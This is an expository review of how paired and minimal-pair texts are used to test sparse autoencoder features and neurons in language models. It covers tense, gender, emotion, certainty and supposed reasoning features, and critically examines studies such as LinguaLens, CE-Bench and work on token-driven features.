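|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate responses | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
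| Confident praise only | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both features have an average response of 2 for sentiment and 2 for certainty, so their rows in the response table and their selectivity scores would be identical. They differ in the interaction between the two dimensions, since the confident-praise feature responds to certainty only when the person is pleased.

A feature for confident praise would be a good feature, and it scores badly only because the table has no column for it. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point with an electrical circuit, in which voltage equals current times resistance. A feature that tracks voltage responds to both current and resistance, so it would look unselective in a table with columns for only those two quantities. If the table had a voltage column, the feature would match it perfectly. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on the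 intended use and cannot be determined from the representation.

Whether low selectivity is a fault therefore depends on the label and the use. If B is labelled "certainty", the label is wrong. If someone uses B to detect overconfident answers, it will respond more weakly or not at all to confident statements of bad news, whichever of the two patterns it follows. If the label is "confident praise", the feature should fire on confident praise, stay off for hedged praise and for confident criticism, and respond negligibly to gender and tense. The pattern in the top row of the table fails that test, because the feature is half as active on "certainly upset" as on "certainly pleased".

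## What have paired texts shown about features in language models?

Researchers comparing paired texts have found features that respond reliably to tense, politeness, emotion and hedging. It is less clear that they respond to nothing else, and changing a single feature often has little effect on what the model writes. In the broadest study, LinguaLens, Jing and colleagues tested 99 linguistic phenomena in English and 46 in Chinese.

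### How LinguaLens scores a feature

Jing and colleagues chose phenomena from linguistics textbooks, ranging from the past tense to metaphor. For each, they wrote five pairs by hand, had a language model expand the set to 50, and edited the results. A typical pair for the linking verb "be" is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse". The guidelines require both sentences to be grammatical, but one published sample for verbal suffixes changes "stabilize the situation" to "stable the situation". A feature that separates those two sentences may be responding to the grammatical error.

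The model was Llama-3.1-8B, made by Meta, with an SAE for each of its 32 layers. A feature counts as "on" in a sentence if it reaches its own median activation over the whole corpus. (A feature that is silent in most sentences has a median of zero, which every sentence reaches, so the rule needs a higher threshold there.) Two probabilities then describe each feature:

$$PS = P(\text{on with the phenomenon} \mid \text{off without it})$$

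$$PN = P(\text{off without the phenomenon} \mid \text{on with it})$$

PS is the probability of sufficiency. It takes the pairs in which the feature is off without the phenomenon, and gives the share in which adding the phenomenon turns it on. PN, the probability of necessity, takes the pairs in which the feature is on with the phenomenon, and gives the share in which removing the phenomenon turns it off. The feature's score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

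$$FRC = \frac{2 \cdot PS \cdot PN}{PS + PN}$$

It is easier to see what this measures by counting pairs. Suppose that in 50 pairs a feature is on only with the phenomenon in 30, on in both sentences in 8, and off in both in 12. Then PS is 30/42 = 0.71, PN is 30/38 = 0.79, and the score is 0.75. If we call these three counts $a$, $b$ and $c$, the formula reduces to

$$FRC = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

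The formula leaves out pairs in which the feature is on only for the text *without* the phenomenon. A feature that is on only for the text with the phenomenon in 5 pairs, and only for the text without it in the other 45, gets a perfect score of 1 even though it mostly does the opposite of what its label describes. GPT-4o should catch such cases in a later step, when it inspects the activations of the ten highest-scoring features and rejects those that don't fit.

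The table gives the averages for the features that passed.

| Domain | Chinese PS | Chinese PN | Chinese FRC | English PS | English PN | English FRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Syntax | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Semantics | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Pragmatics | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

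If no pairs show the opposite of the expected difference, a feature that scores 0.64 separates about 47% of the pairs, and one that scores 0.86 separates about 75%. These are substantial responses, but Jing and colleagues ranked and scored the features on the same pairs, so scores on new pairs would probably be lower.

Features with high scores often failed when linguists reviewed them. Three linguists examined 290 candidates and accepted 121, less than half. GPT-4o agreed with their verdict on 279 (96%), which makes it a reasonable substitute for the linguists at this task.

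Jing and colleagues tested whether three features also fired on phenomena related to their targets. The past-tense feature fired on all 80 past-tense sentences and on none of the 80 sentences for each of the suffixes -er, -ing, -less and -ness. A feature for contrasts fired on 76 of 80 target sentences and a feature for intransitive verbs on 74 of 80, and neither fired on any control. Related phenomena are good controls, but the past-tense feature might still respond to gender, sentiment or certainty.

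### Do the LinguaLens features affect the output?

To test whether the model uses the features, Jing and colleagues set a feature to 10 (enhancement) or 0 (ablation) while the model generated text. GPT-4o then compared this text with the unaltered output. An enhancement succeeded if the phenomenon became more prominent, and an ablation succeeded if it became less prominent. They repeated the test with random features from the same layer as a control.

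| Feature | Enhanced | Random control | Ablated | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% |
| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% |
| Causality | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% |
| Simile | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% |

The paper concludes that all the features have clear causal effects, but its table supports that for politeness at best. The paper reports 50 runs per feature. If that means 50 runs in each cell, Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, gives *p*-values of about 0.01 for enhancing politeness and for enhancing linking verbs, and 0.02 for ablating politeness. The other seven comparisons all have *p*-values above 0.05. For the past tense, 12% against 4% would be six successes against two (*p* ≈ 0.27), and 48% against 44% would be 24 against 22.

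The samples may have been smaller than that. All twenty percentages in the table are multiples of 4, as they would be with 25 runs per cell. Each feature's 50 runs may have been split between enhancement and ablation. With 25 runs per cell, none of the ten comparisons is significant at the 0.05 level.

The ablation controls also have suspiciously high success rates. Most SAE features are off at any given token, so setting random ones to zero should rarely change anything. A control success rate of 44% therefore probably reflects chance differences between generated texts, or guesses by GPT-4o.

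Enhancement has a different problem, because it sets features to 10, which is far outside the normal range. In layer 8, which contains the past-tense feature, the selected English morphology features had an average maximum of 0.35, so 10 is almost 30 times as high. The enhanced output contained more past-tense forms but was barely coherent. The same setting was much less extreme for the politeness feature in layer 31, since English pragmatic features in layer 30 had an average maximum of about 2.

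Jing and colleagues combine the two effects into a single score after adjusting for the controls. Politeness scores 46.9 and the past tense 8.3. The simile feature scores 6.9 even though ablating it worked less often than ablating random features, because the formula counts a negative effect as a positive one of half the size. The simile feature would have scored zero if ablating it had made no difference.

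The paper suggests that the results may be weak because other features compensate when one is removed. But changing up to four simile or politeness features at once hardly widened the gap over random features. The past-tense feature, for example, detects past tense almost perfectly but has not been shown to influence the output.

### Grading a whole SAE with pairs of stories

Researchers can also use paired texts to grade an SAE as a whole. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) designed *CE-Bench* to do this without a language model as judge, since a judge's answers can vary from run to run. They sampled 1,000 familiar subjects from the public database WikiData and had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of stories about each. In each pair, one story shows the subject in an extreme form and the other shows its opposite.

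These pairs are much looser than minimal pairs. For the subject "computer", one story is about the Apex Computer, which maps global weather and designs molecules. The other is about the Null Device, which sits in a dusty corner and cannot add two numbers. The stories differ in mood, events and most of their words, so the feature that differs most between them could be responding to any of these differences.

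To score an SAE, Gulko and colleagues average each feature's activation over all the tokens of a story. Write $V_{1,i}$ and $V_{2,i}$ for feature $i$'s averages on the two stories, and $A_i$ for the average of their sum over the whole dataset. Apart from some rescaling, the score has these parts:

$$C = \max_i |V_{1,i} - V_{2,i}| \qquad I = \max_i |V_{1,i} + V_{2,i} - A_i|$$

$$\text{score} = C + I - 0.25\,S$$

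$C$ is the largest difference between the stories, and $I$ shows whether some feature is unusually active for this subject. The paper calls $I$ an independence score, but it does not test whether two dimensions of meaning have separate features. $S$ is the SAE's sparsity value, presumably higher when more features are active. Because $C$ and $I$ are maxima, they depend on one or two features per pair and do not measure the thousands of others.

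Gulko and colleagues checked the score against SAEBench, an existing collection of tests in which a language model describes features and then predicts their activations from the descriptions. They took every pair among 48 SAEs and tested whether the same one scored higher on both benchmarks. This was true for 77.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, and the rank correlation was 0.71.

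Much of this agreement comes from the sparsity term. The story scores alone ($C + I$) agree with SAEBench on 70.1% of the pairs, and sparsity alone agrees on 70.9%. Adding the scores from 5,000 pairs of stories to sparsity therefore raises agreement by about six percentage points. This gain may be slightly overstated, since Gulko and colleagues chose the weight 0.25 to maximise the agreement.

They also found that wider SAEs score higher and take this as a sign that more features allow cleaner separation of concepts. That may be right, but the highest score among 65,000 features also tends to exceed the highest among 4,000, whatever the features mean.

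### How many neurons does tense need?

Karwa and Singh used closer pairs but tested neurons instead of SAE features. They took the last layer of three models (BERT, GPT-2 and MPNet), averaged the activations over each sentence, and gave every neuron an importance score for each property:

$$EDI = 0.6\,W + 0.2\,M + 0.2\,R$$

$W$ is the strength of the evidence from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, and is larger for smaller *p*-values. $M$ is the mutual information, or how much the neuron's value reveals about which sentence of the pair it came from. $R$ is the neuron's weight in a classifier that keeps only the most useful neurons, and is zero if the classifier drops it. All three are rescaled from 0 to 1.

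The score can rank neurons within a property, but it is a poor measure of how strongly a model represents that property. In BERT, the top neuron for tense scores 0.94 and the top neuron for synonyms scores 0.88, even though the sentences in a synonym pair have no intended order for a neuron to track.

Karwa and Singh added neurons to a classifier one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, until it reached 95% of the accuracy it achieves with all the neurons.

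| Property | Example | BERT | GPT-2 | MPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | "flows" / "flowed" | 11 | 76 | 17 |
| Polarity | "passed" / "failed" | 8 | 28 | 6 |
| Factuality | "is red" / "could be red" | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Negation | "is successful" / "is not successful" | 11 | 6 | 26 |
| Intensifier | "is easy" / "is surprisingly easy" | 19 | 4 | 347 |
| Voice | "won the game" / "was won by the team" | 30 | 1 | 263 |

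The number of neurons needed for the same property varies enormously between models. The pattern in the GPT-2 column may have little to do with meaning. The four properties whose edits add words need between one and six neurons, while tense and polarity, whose edits usually don't, need 76 and 28. GPT-2 may have neurons whose average tracks sentence length. Length can't be the whole explanation, because swapping "the bird" and "a bird" adds no words and also needs only one neuron in GPT-2.

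The top neurons for one property often predict another. In BERT, the top 25 neurons for tense distinguish the sentences of a factuality pair with 96.5% accuracy and those of a negation pair with 91.0%. Information about these properties seems to be spread so widely in BERT that many sets of 25 neurons can predict them. Karwa and Singh also ranked neurons on pairs of unrelated sentences, where the ranking is close to arbitrary, and the top 25 from that list still identify tense with 91.5% accuracy. The overlap is therefore not good evidence that BERT represents tense, certainty and negation in the same place. In GPT-2, by contrast, no other property's top neurons exceeded 75.3% accuracy on tense.

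### Grammar in 23 languages

Researchers can also check a feature's label by translating the text. A feature for the past tense in general should respond to it in French as well as in English, while a feature for the letters "-ed" should not.

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* tested this on Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. The main analysis used annotated natural sentences, not minimal pairs. The researchers trained a probe on middle-layer activations for each grammatical concept in each language. They estimated how much every SAE feature influenced each probe's output and compared the 32 most influential features across languages.

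For some concepts, up to half of these features were shared. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When the researchers ablated every feature that at least two languages shared, the average accuracy of the Llama probes fell to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%. So a small group of features provides most of what the probes use in many languages. But the researchers added the probes to the model, so this does not show that the model relies on the same features when it writes.

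The study also found that pairs of grammatical values, such as "plural" and "past", shared an average of 13.9% of their multilingual features, but "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6%. The paper attributes this to words that mark both at once, like the French *il* ("he"). Another possible explanation is that masculine words are more often singular in the natural sentences used for the study. A probe for masculine gender could then improve its accuracy by using features for singular number, even if the model represents the two separately. A crossed design would remove that correlation.

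Jing and colleagues made a similar comparison for 24 phenomena that exist in both English and Chinese. They found more overlap for semantics and pragmatics than for morphology and syntax. This is not surprising, since Chinese verbs do not change form for tense, and the two languages may express the same grammatical function with quite different words.

### The same sentence in two voices

Speech allows a stricter comparison than writing because the words can stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, a speech model read bland sentences such as "The train stopped at the next station" in a fixed speaker's voice, while a separate recording set the emotion to angry, happy, sad or neutral. The paper compared the firing rates of 4,096 SAE features across 43,408 readings.

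The six best features for anger fired in every angry reading and in no neutral one. The top six for anger, happiness and sadness did not overlap, so no single "emotional voice" feature appeared in all three lists. But a feature that ranks first for anger could still rank twentieth for happiness, so this doesn't show that the anger features don't respond to the other emotions. Testing that would require comparing angry and happy readings directly.

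Pitch and loudness can also confound tests of emotion features. Raising one emotion-related feature increased the average pitch by 23 hertz and made the voice louder, but did not significantly change duration. The feature may therefore represent a high, loud voice, which more than one emotion can produce.

When the researchers raised the six selected features during neutral speech, the result sounded more like the intended emotion. The difference was small on an automatic measure of similarity to real angry speech, which gave 0.912 for the selected features and 0.892 for six random ones. It was larger when twenty human listeners rated how accurately the speech expressed the target emotions. They gave 3.22 out of 5 for the selected features and 1.82 for the random ones.

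The result also depended on how features were chosen. Selecting them by how strongly they activate, instead of how often, gave a similarity of 0.822 for anger, lower than for random features.

### Hedging and certainty

Paired tests of certainty appear to be rarer than those of gender, tense or sentiment. Jing and colleagues' dataset includes pairs for epistemic modality (how speakers express likelihood), but the averages in the table above combine them with other phenomena. Karwa and Singh's factuality pairs in effect test certainty, although the hedged sentence is also longer.

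The most direct evidence comes from interventions. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) ranked SAE features for certainty and for uncertainty, then changed the top 20 of each while the model generated text. In 34 cases, the model had failed to express uncertainty when it should have. Multiplying the uncertainty features by 1.5 corrected 23 of these, and multiplying them by 2.5 or more corrected 32. Where the model had hedged correctly, suppressing the same features reduced the hedging rate from 99% to zero. Changing random features had no effect in either direction.

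By contrast, suppressing the features for certainty left the model sounding certain in 100% of cases. A plausible explanation is that certainty is the default. "She was pleased" is a confident statement without any word that marks it as one, so the model may need extra features to hedge but none to assert. In that case, certainty and uncertainty are not two ends of one scale inside the model. A test that compares only "certainly pleased" with "possibly pleased" could not show this, because it would not reveal which word the feature reacts to. Adding the plain "pleased" as a third version would reveal that.

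The uncertainty features also affected a different kind of answer. Tripling them made the model say "I don't know" in 30 of 82 cases where it had wrongly given a definite answer, which raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 82.7%. This suggests that the features represent something more general than words like "might" and "could". But the researchers boosted the features only in cases they knew to be errors. Boosting them everywhere would probably make the model withhold some correct answers too, so the gain in accuracy is a best case.

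### Why the scores are hard to compare

Across the studies, a dimension usually involves a small group of units rather than one. Jing and colleagues found several features for the same phenomenon within a layer. In the speech model, one feature was enough to shift a voice towards happiness, but shifting it towards anger or sadness worked better with several. This may help explain why the interventions on 20 uncertainty features had such large effects while those on single LinguaLens features did not, although the models, prompts and ways of judging the output also differed.

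Each study measures something different, so it is much harder to say whether tense has better features than emotion, or whether one SAE has better features than another.

| Study | What receives the score | How the texts differ | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jing and colleagues | an SAE feature | one linguistic phenomenon | harmonic mean of PS and PN |
| Gulko and colleagues | a whole SAE | opposite stories about one subject | largest differences in activation, minus a sparsity penalty |
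| Karwa and Singh | a neuron | one linguistic property | weighted sum of three rescaled statistics |
| *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* | a list of features | natural sentences with different grammar | share of features in common |
| *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* | an SAE feature | tone of voice | difference in firing rates |

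Even the two measures that score single SAE features can rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose one feature fires only on the text with the phenomenon in 30 of 50 pairs and on neither text in the other 20. Another fires only on the text with the phenomenon in 25 pairs, only on the text without it in 20, and on neither in 5. The LinguaLens formula gives 0.75 for the first feature and 0.91 for the second, while the difference in firing rates is 0.60 for the first and 0.10 for the second.

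Overlap figures also depend on the wording of the texts. An informal experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, compared ten abstract terms such as "censorship" with ten concrete ones such as "limestone". The features active for the two groups overlapped by 6% in sentence frames written to suit each group, about 17% to 24% in neutral frames, and 33% in sentences from Wikipedia. Twenty terms are too few to put much weight on these values, but the difference between an overlap of 14% in one study and 40% in another could easily come from the sentences used.

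A simple improvement would be to publish four counts for every feature: the number of pairs in which it is on in both texts, in neither, only in the first, and only in the second. Readers could then calculate PS, PN and the difference in firing rates, and see how often the feature was on only in the text where it should have been off.

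## Is the feature responding to the meaning or to a word?

Minimal pairs remove differences of topic, but the two sentences often still differ by a single word. In pairs like "She was pleased" and "He was pleased", the person's gender and the first word always change together. A feature that detects female people would therefore get the same effect size and selectivity score as one that detects the word "she". Adding more pairs doesn't help if they all use "she" and "he", and neither does crossing gender with tense and sentiment.

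A marker is the word or form that signals a dimension of meaning. To tell whether a feature responds to the marker or to the meaning, a researcher needs pairs with different markers, and some pairs in which the marker appears without the meaning. The table shows how three possible gender features would respond.

| Pair | Detects "she" | Detects feminine pronouns | Detects female people |
|---|---|---|---|
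| "She was pleased" / "He was pleased" | response | response | response |
| "I thanked her" / "I thanked him" | no response | response | response |
| "The actress was pleased" / "The actor was pleased" | no response | no response | response |
| "Maria was pleased" / "Mario was pleased" | no response | no response | response |
| "The ship lost her mast" / "The ship lost its mast" | no response | response | no response |

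Even comparing activations at a later word, such as "pleased", does not rule out a feature that fires on every word after "she", whoever the pronoun refers to.

Some features detect a single word. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines features that fire on one vocabulary item and its grammatical variants. For models of similar size, these features were 46 times rarer in Llama Scope than in Gemma Scope, both public collections of SAEs. The risk of mistaking a response to a word for a response to its meaning therefore depends on the SAE as well as on the pairs.

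### Testing on unseen markers

Even when a test mixes several markers, an average over all the pairs can hide a feature that responds to only one of them. Suppose 60% of the pairs use "she" and "he" and the rest use nouns and names. A feature that responds equally to every "she"/"he" pair and not at all to the others has a $d_z$ of $\sqrt{0.6/0.4} = 1.22$, which counts as large. Reporting the responses for each marker separately would reveal the problem.

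A stricter test is to choose the feature on some markers and score it on others. The researcher might select the best gender feature using pronouns, test it on nouns and names, and then swap the two sets. Holding out templates is not enough, because "she" can still appear in both halves of the data. The researcher should likewise train a probe on one set of markers and test it on another.

For tense, the markers could include "is"/"was", "has gone"/"had gone" and "tomorrow"/"yesterday". The verb "cut" is useful because its present and past forms look the same. In "Yesterday they cut the grass" and "Tomorrow they cut the grass", only the first word shows the time. If a feature chosen on "is" and "was" also responds at "grass" in this pair, it can't be detecting only the word "was".

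In an extreme version of this split, *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) trained SAEs on texts that implied a class of animal but never named it. It then compared the 32 strongest features on the class word with the 32 most frequent features across texts that implied the class. The lists shared 15 features for mammals, 22 for birds, 23 for fish and 25 for reptiles. Many features therefore fire both on a class word and on texts that only imply the class, although some of the shared features may fire on any text about animals.

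A large effect size does not show that a feature responds to meaning rather than wording. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, presented the same content in several forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight", and looked for features that specialised in each form. Their average Cohen's *d* was 5.11 in GPT-2 Small and 7.22 in Gemma 2 9B, many times the usual threshold for a large effect. A feature for arithmetic should have been on the lists for all three arithmetic forms, but the lists for two forms of the same topic had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B.

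The effect sizes could not have shown this, because the author compared each form with texts on other topics but not with other forms of the same topic. Across all features together, texts on the same topic resembled each other more than texts on different topics did. The SAEs therefore carried information about the topic, but the most specialised features mostly tracked the notation or wording.

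### Are "reasoning features" detectors of words like "wait"?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* looked for features that fire when a text contains step-by-step reasoning. The researchers compared ordinary text with each of two collections of worked reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens. For every feature they took the maximum activation in each piece, computed Cohen's *d* between reasoning and ordinary text, and kept the 100 features with the largest *d*. They did this in 22 configurations covering six models, several layers, both collections and, for one model, two other ways of ranking features.

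The researchers then tested whether a few words were enough to activate each candidate feature. A feature for reasoning should hardly react to a stray "wait" in a text without reasoning. For each feature, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts and inserted three of them into ordinary text, either at the start, scattered through it or in place of other words. Other versions inserted short phrases. The researchers used 500 texts with insertions and 500 without, and classified each feature by the strongest effect from any of eight insertion methods. The table gives the results for the 14 main configurations.

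| Category | Effect of the inserted tokens | Share of candidates | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of at least 0.8, *p* < 0.01 | 23–66% | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | *d* from 0.5 to 0.8, *p* < 0.01 | 6–16% | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | *d* from 0.2 to 0.5, *p* < 0.05 | 14–25% | 18% |
| Context-dependent | *d* below 0.2, or *p* of at least 0.05 | 10–55% | 26% |

The first three categories together make up 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the configuration. In the other eight configurations, they make up 43% to 96%. Choosing the best of eight methods makes a positive result more likely, but with 500 texts in each group, fewer than one feature in a hundred would exceed a *d* of 0.2 by chance.

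The headline range includes weak effects, and the average falls from 74% to 56% if we count only features with a *d* of at least 0.5. In the one configuration for which the paper reports activation strength, inserting tokens raised the mean from 417 to 550, close to the 558 of real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text, so the inserted words did not fully reproduce the effect of reasoning text on a typical feature. The test shows only that certain words are enough to raise a feature's activation. A feature that responds both to "wait" and to a change of plan without that word would still count as token-driven.

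### Counterexamples written by a language model

The researchers examined 248 of the context-dependent features from the main configurations more closely. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and most activating texts, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- A false positive is a text that fits the pattern but contains no reasoning. It counted if the feature's activation exceeded half its maximum on the reasoning texts.
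- A false negative is a paraphrase that keeps the reasoning but changes the wording. It counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B fired on a solution that began with "I" and a plan to examine the numbers, then subtracted 4 stickers from 7. It did not fire on a paraphrase that gave the same subtraction without the first-person planning. But it did fire on "To serve the colony effectively, I first comprehensively filtered the water supply." Gemini's conclusion was that the feature detects a style that combines "I" with words such as "first" and "effectively".

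A feature counted as a genuine reasoning feature only if it fired reliably on reasoning, kept firing when the text was paraphrased, and did not fire on texts that merely shared its typical phrases. None of the 248 features met these criteria, and Gemini rejected 236 of them with high confidence.

This is a demanding standard. Gemini could make up to ten attempts per feature, with five texts of each kind per attempt, and stopped once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind. A feature that classified 90% of such texts correctly would probably still fail, since 50 texts of each kind would yield about five errors. But errors seem to have been more common than that, because Gemini needed at most two attempts, or ten texts of each kind, for three-quarters of the 153 features whose attempts the paper counted. A more serious concern is that Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the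 verdicts. Some of its false positives were instructions for physical tasks, such as ironing a shirt, but planning a task in steps is arguably a simple form of reasoning.

Other researchers use words typical of reasoning to find reasoning features. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, listed ten words that are much more common in a reasoning model's output than in ordinary solutions. They ranked features by how much of their activation fell near these words, with a penalty for features that covered only part of the list. From the top 200, they hand-picked 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The penalty makes it harder for a feature that detects only one word to score well, but a feature that detects several of the listed words would still pass.

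Galichin and colleagues also found that amplifying some of these features made the model more accurate. The best of the seven features they report raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. This does not show that the feature represents reasoning, because amplifying it may make the model write "wait" more often, and the word itself may lead the model to check its work.

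### Why sparsity could favour a fixed cue

The reasoning study also offers a mathematical explanation for these results. Suppose that a model's activations on a reasoning text have two parts:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The first part is a cue such as "wait", which always points in the same direction $v_1$ and has strength $a$. The second part is the content of the reasoning, which varies from text to text. It has typical strength $b$, and $g$ spreads it at random over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE has one feature for each direction, so it could reproduce the activations perfectly without a sparsity penalty.

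With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best solution moves every feature's activation toward zero by $\lambda/2$, and sets it to zero if its absolute value was smaller than that. (This simplified version allows negative activations.) This removes little of the cue, whose strength all lies in one direction, but much more of the content, because each of its directions carries only a small amount.

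If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, every activation shrinks by 0.2. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared strength. The content starts out as strong as the cue, and the table shows how much of its squared strength it keeps on average.

| Directions that share the content | Squared strength kept |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% |

The theorem states that the expected squared strength of the recovered content is at most

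$$b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

where $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. This limit falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. The researchers prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of features active.

The argument assumes that the content has no fixed direction of its own. If all reasoning texts shared some stable component besides the cue, the SAE could represent that component just as efficiently. The theorem therefore explains how an SAE can favor a cue over the content, but it doesn't prove that SAEs lack reasoning features. The researchers present it as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

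The type of SAE may also matter. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over spans of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on single tokens. They point out that "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word "wait" but no change of plan, while a sentence about turning back from a blocked route describes a change of plan without using "wait". After they removed such cue words from reasoning texts, one of their SAEs still detected 66% of the passages in which the model abandoned an approach, while two SAEs trained on single tokens detected less than 5%.

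For minimal pairs, however, this averaging has the same drawback as mean pooling, since it dilutes a change at a single token.

### What carries over to minimal pairs

The reasoning study compared collections of texts, not minimal pairs. Mathematics solutions and web pages differ in topic, vocabulary and style, so many features that separate them detect phrases. Matched pairs would have kept some of these features from becoming candidates. The study's estimate that 45% to 90% of features are word detectors therefore does not necessarily apply to features found with minimal pairs.

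The feature may still be responding to a cue word, because matching the rest of the text cannot remove a word that is part of the tested difference. In one respect this problem is worse than with reasoning texts, because a badly designed set of gender pairs has "she" in every feminine text, while only some reasoning texts contain "wait".

The theorem is less of a problem for gender or tense than for reasoning. There are many ways to reason, but "female" may add a similar component to the activations whether the text has "she", "actress" or "Maria". An SAE could then keep the meaning as easily as the marker. Certainty might be harder, since speakers can hedge with a single adverb or with a sentence about how little they know.

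The insertion test is easy to adapt. The researcher adds "she" to texts that do not mention a woman, perhaps in a sentence about the word itself, and checks whether the "female" feature fires. The paraphrase test replaces "she" with another expression for the same woman and checks whether the feature still fires.

### Does the feature fire on new examples?

A feature can also miss texts that closely resemble the ones it fires on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts on which the feature fires and asked for ten new ones with the same property. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which the feature fires. The method does not use a label for the feature, so a bad label cannot cause a low score.

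Most features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 2B did well. But of 1,347 features that had scored highly on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. To check whether the new texts were fair, human judges compared some of the texts that failed to activate the feature with the original examples, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of these texts as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature.

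The figure of about 6% may underestimate the share of insensitive features in the whole SAE. Tian and colleagues excluded most of the features they sampled, because those features were too rare or stopped firing when the example was shortened, and they note that these exclusions may favour simpler features. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs.

One known cause of such misses is absorption, in which a specific feature fires in place of a general one. A "mathematics" feature may stay off in texts about algebra because an "algebra" feature fires instead. Similarly, a gender feature might respond to "she" and "Maria" but not to "actress" if "actress" has its own feature.

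A feature can have high sensitivity without tracking meaning. In one example from Tian and colleagues, a feature fires on texts about watermelons, and every new text contains the word "watermelon", so a feature that detected only that word would get a perfect score. A test of whether the feature responds to the meaning would need new texts that describe the fruit without naming it.

### The same sentence in two alphabets

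Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Converting a sentence changes the written form of every word but not the sentence's language, wording or meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and recorded which SAE features were active in Gemma 3 27B at the last token of each.

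Changing the alphabet altered the set of active features less than rewording did. The Latin and Cyrillic versions had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for an English sentence and its paraphrase. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase had an overlap of 0.39, still three times the 0.13 for unrelated sentences.

Karne then tested individual features whose automatic labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", and that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

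| Version | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

Most of these features do not depend on particular English words, because they fire on Cyrillic Serbian at least about two-thirds of the time. But at layer 53 they miss the Cyrillic version noticeably more often than the Latin one, even though the two have the same meaning. For example, the "Olympic athletes" feature fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that the features may miss more Cyrillic sentences because the training texts contain little Cyrillic Serbian.

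The gap between Serbian and the other two languages is harder to interpret because Karne selected features that already fired on English and Russian, which makes the miss rates for those languages look better. This selection does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets, because neither Serbian version was used to choose the features. The model may still have represented the content when a feature missed, since the feature could have fired earlier in the sentence or a related feature could have fired in its place.

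### When the marker is part of the phenomenon

For grammatical dimensions, separating the marker from the meaning can be a mistake. The English past tense is a set of verb forms, so a feature that fires on those forms is correctly labeled "past tense" even if it doesn't fire on the word "yesterday". Whether it should also respond to other signs of past time depends on the label, as these invented sentences show.

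| Sentence | "Past tense" should fire | "Past time" should fire |
|---|---|---|
| "She was pleased yesterday" | yes | yes |
| "If she was here now, she would help" | yes | no |
| "In 1815, Napoleon loses at Waterloo" | no | yes |
| "She is pleased" | no | no |

Even a grammatical feature should respond to more than one marker. If a feature labeled "past tense" fires on "was" but not on "walked", the label is too broad. The features in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* meet a stricter standard because they are shared across languages, so they can't be responding only to a single English word.

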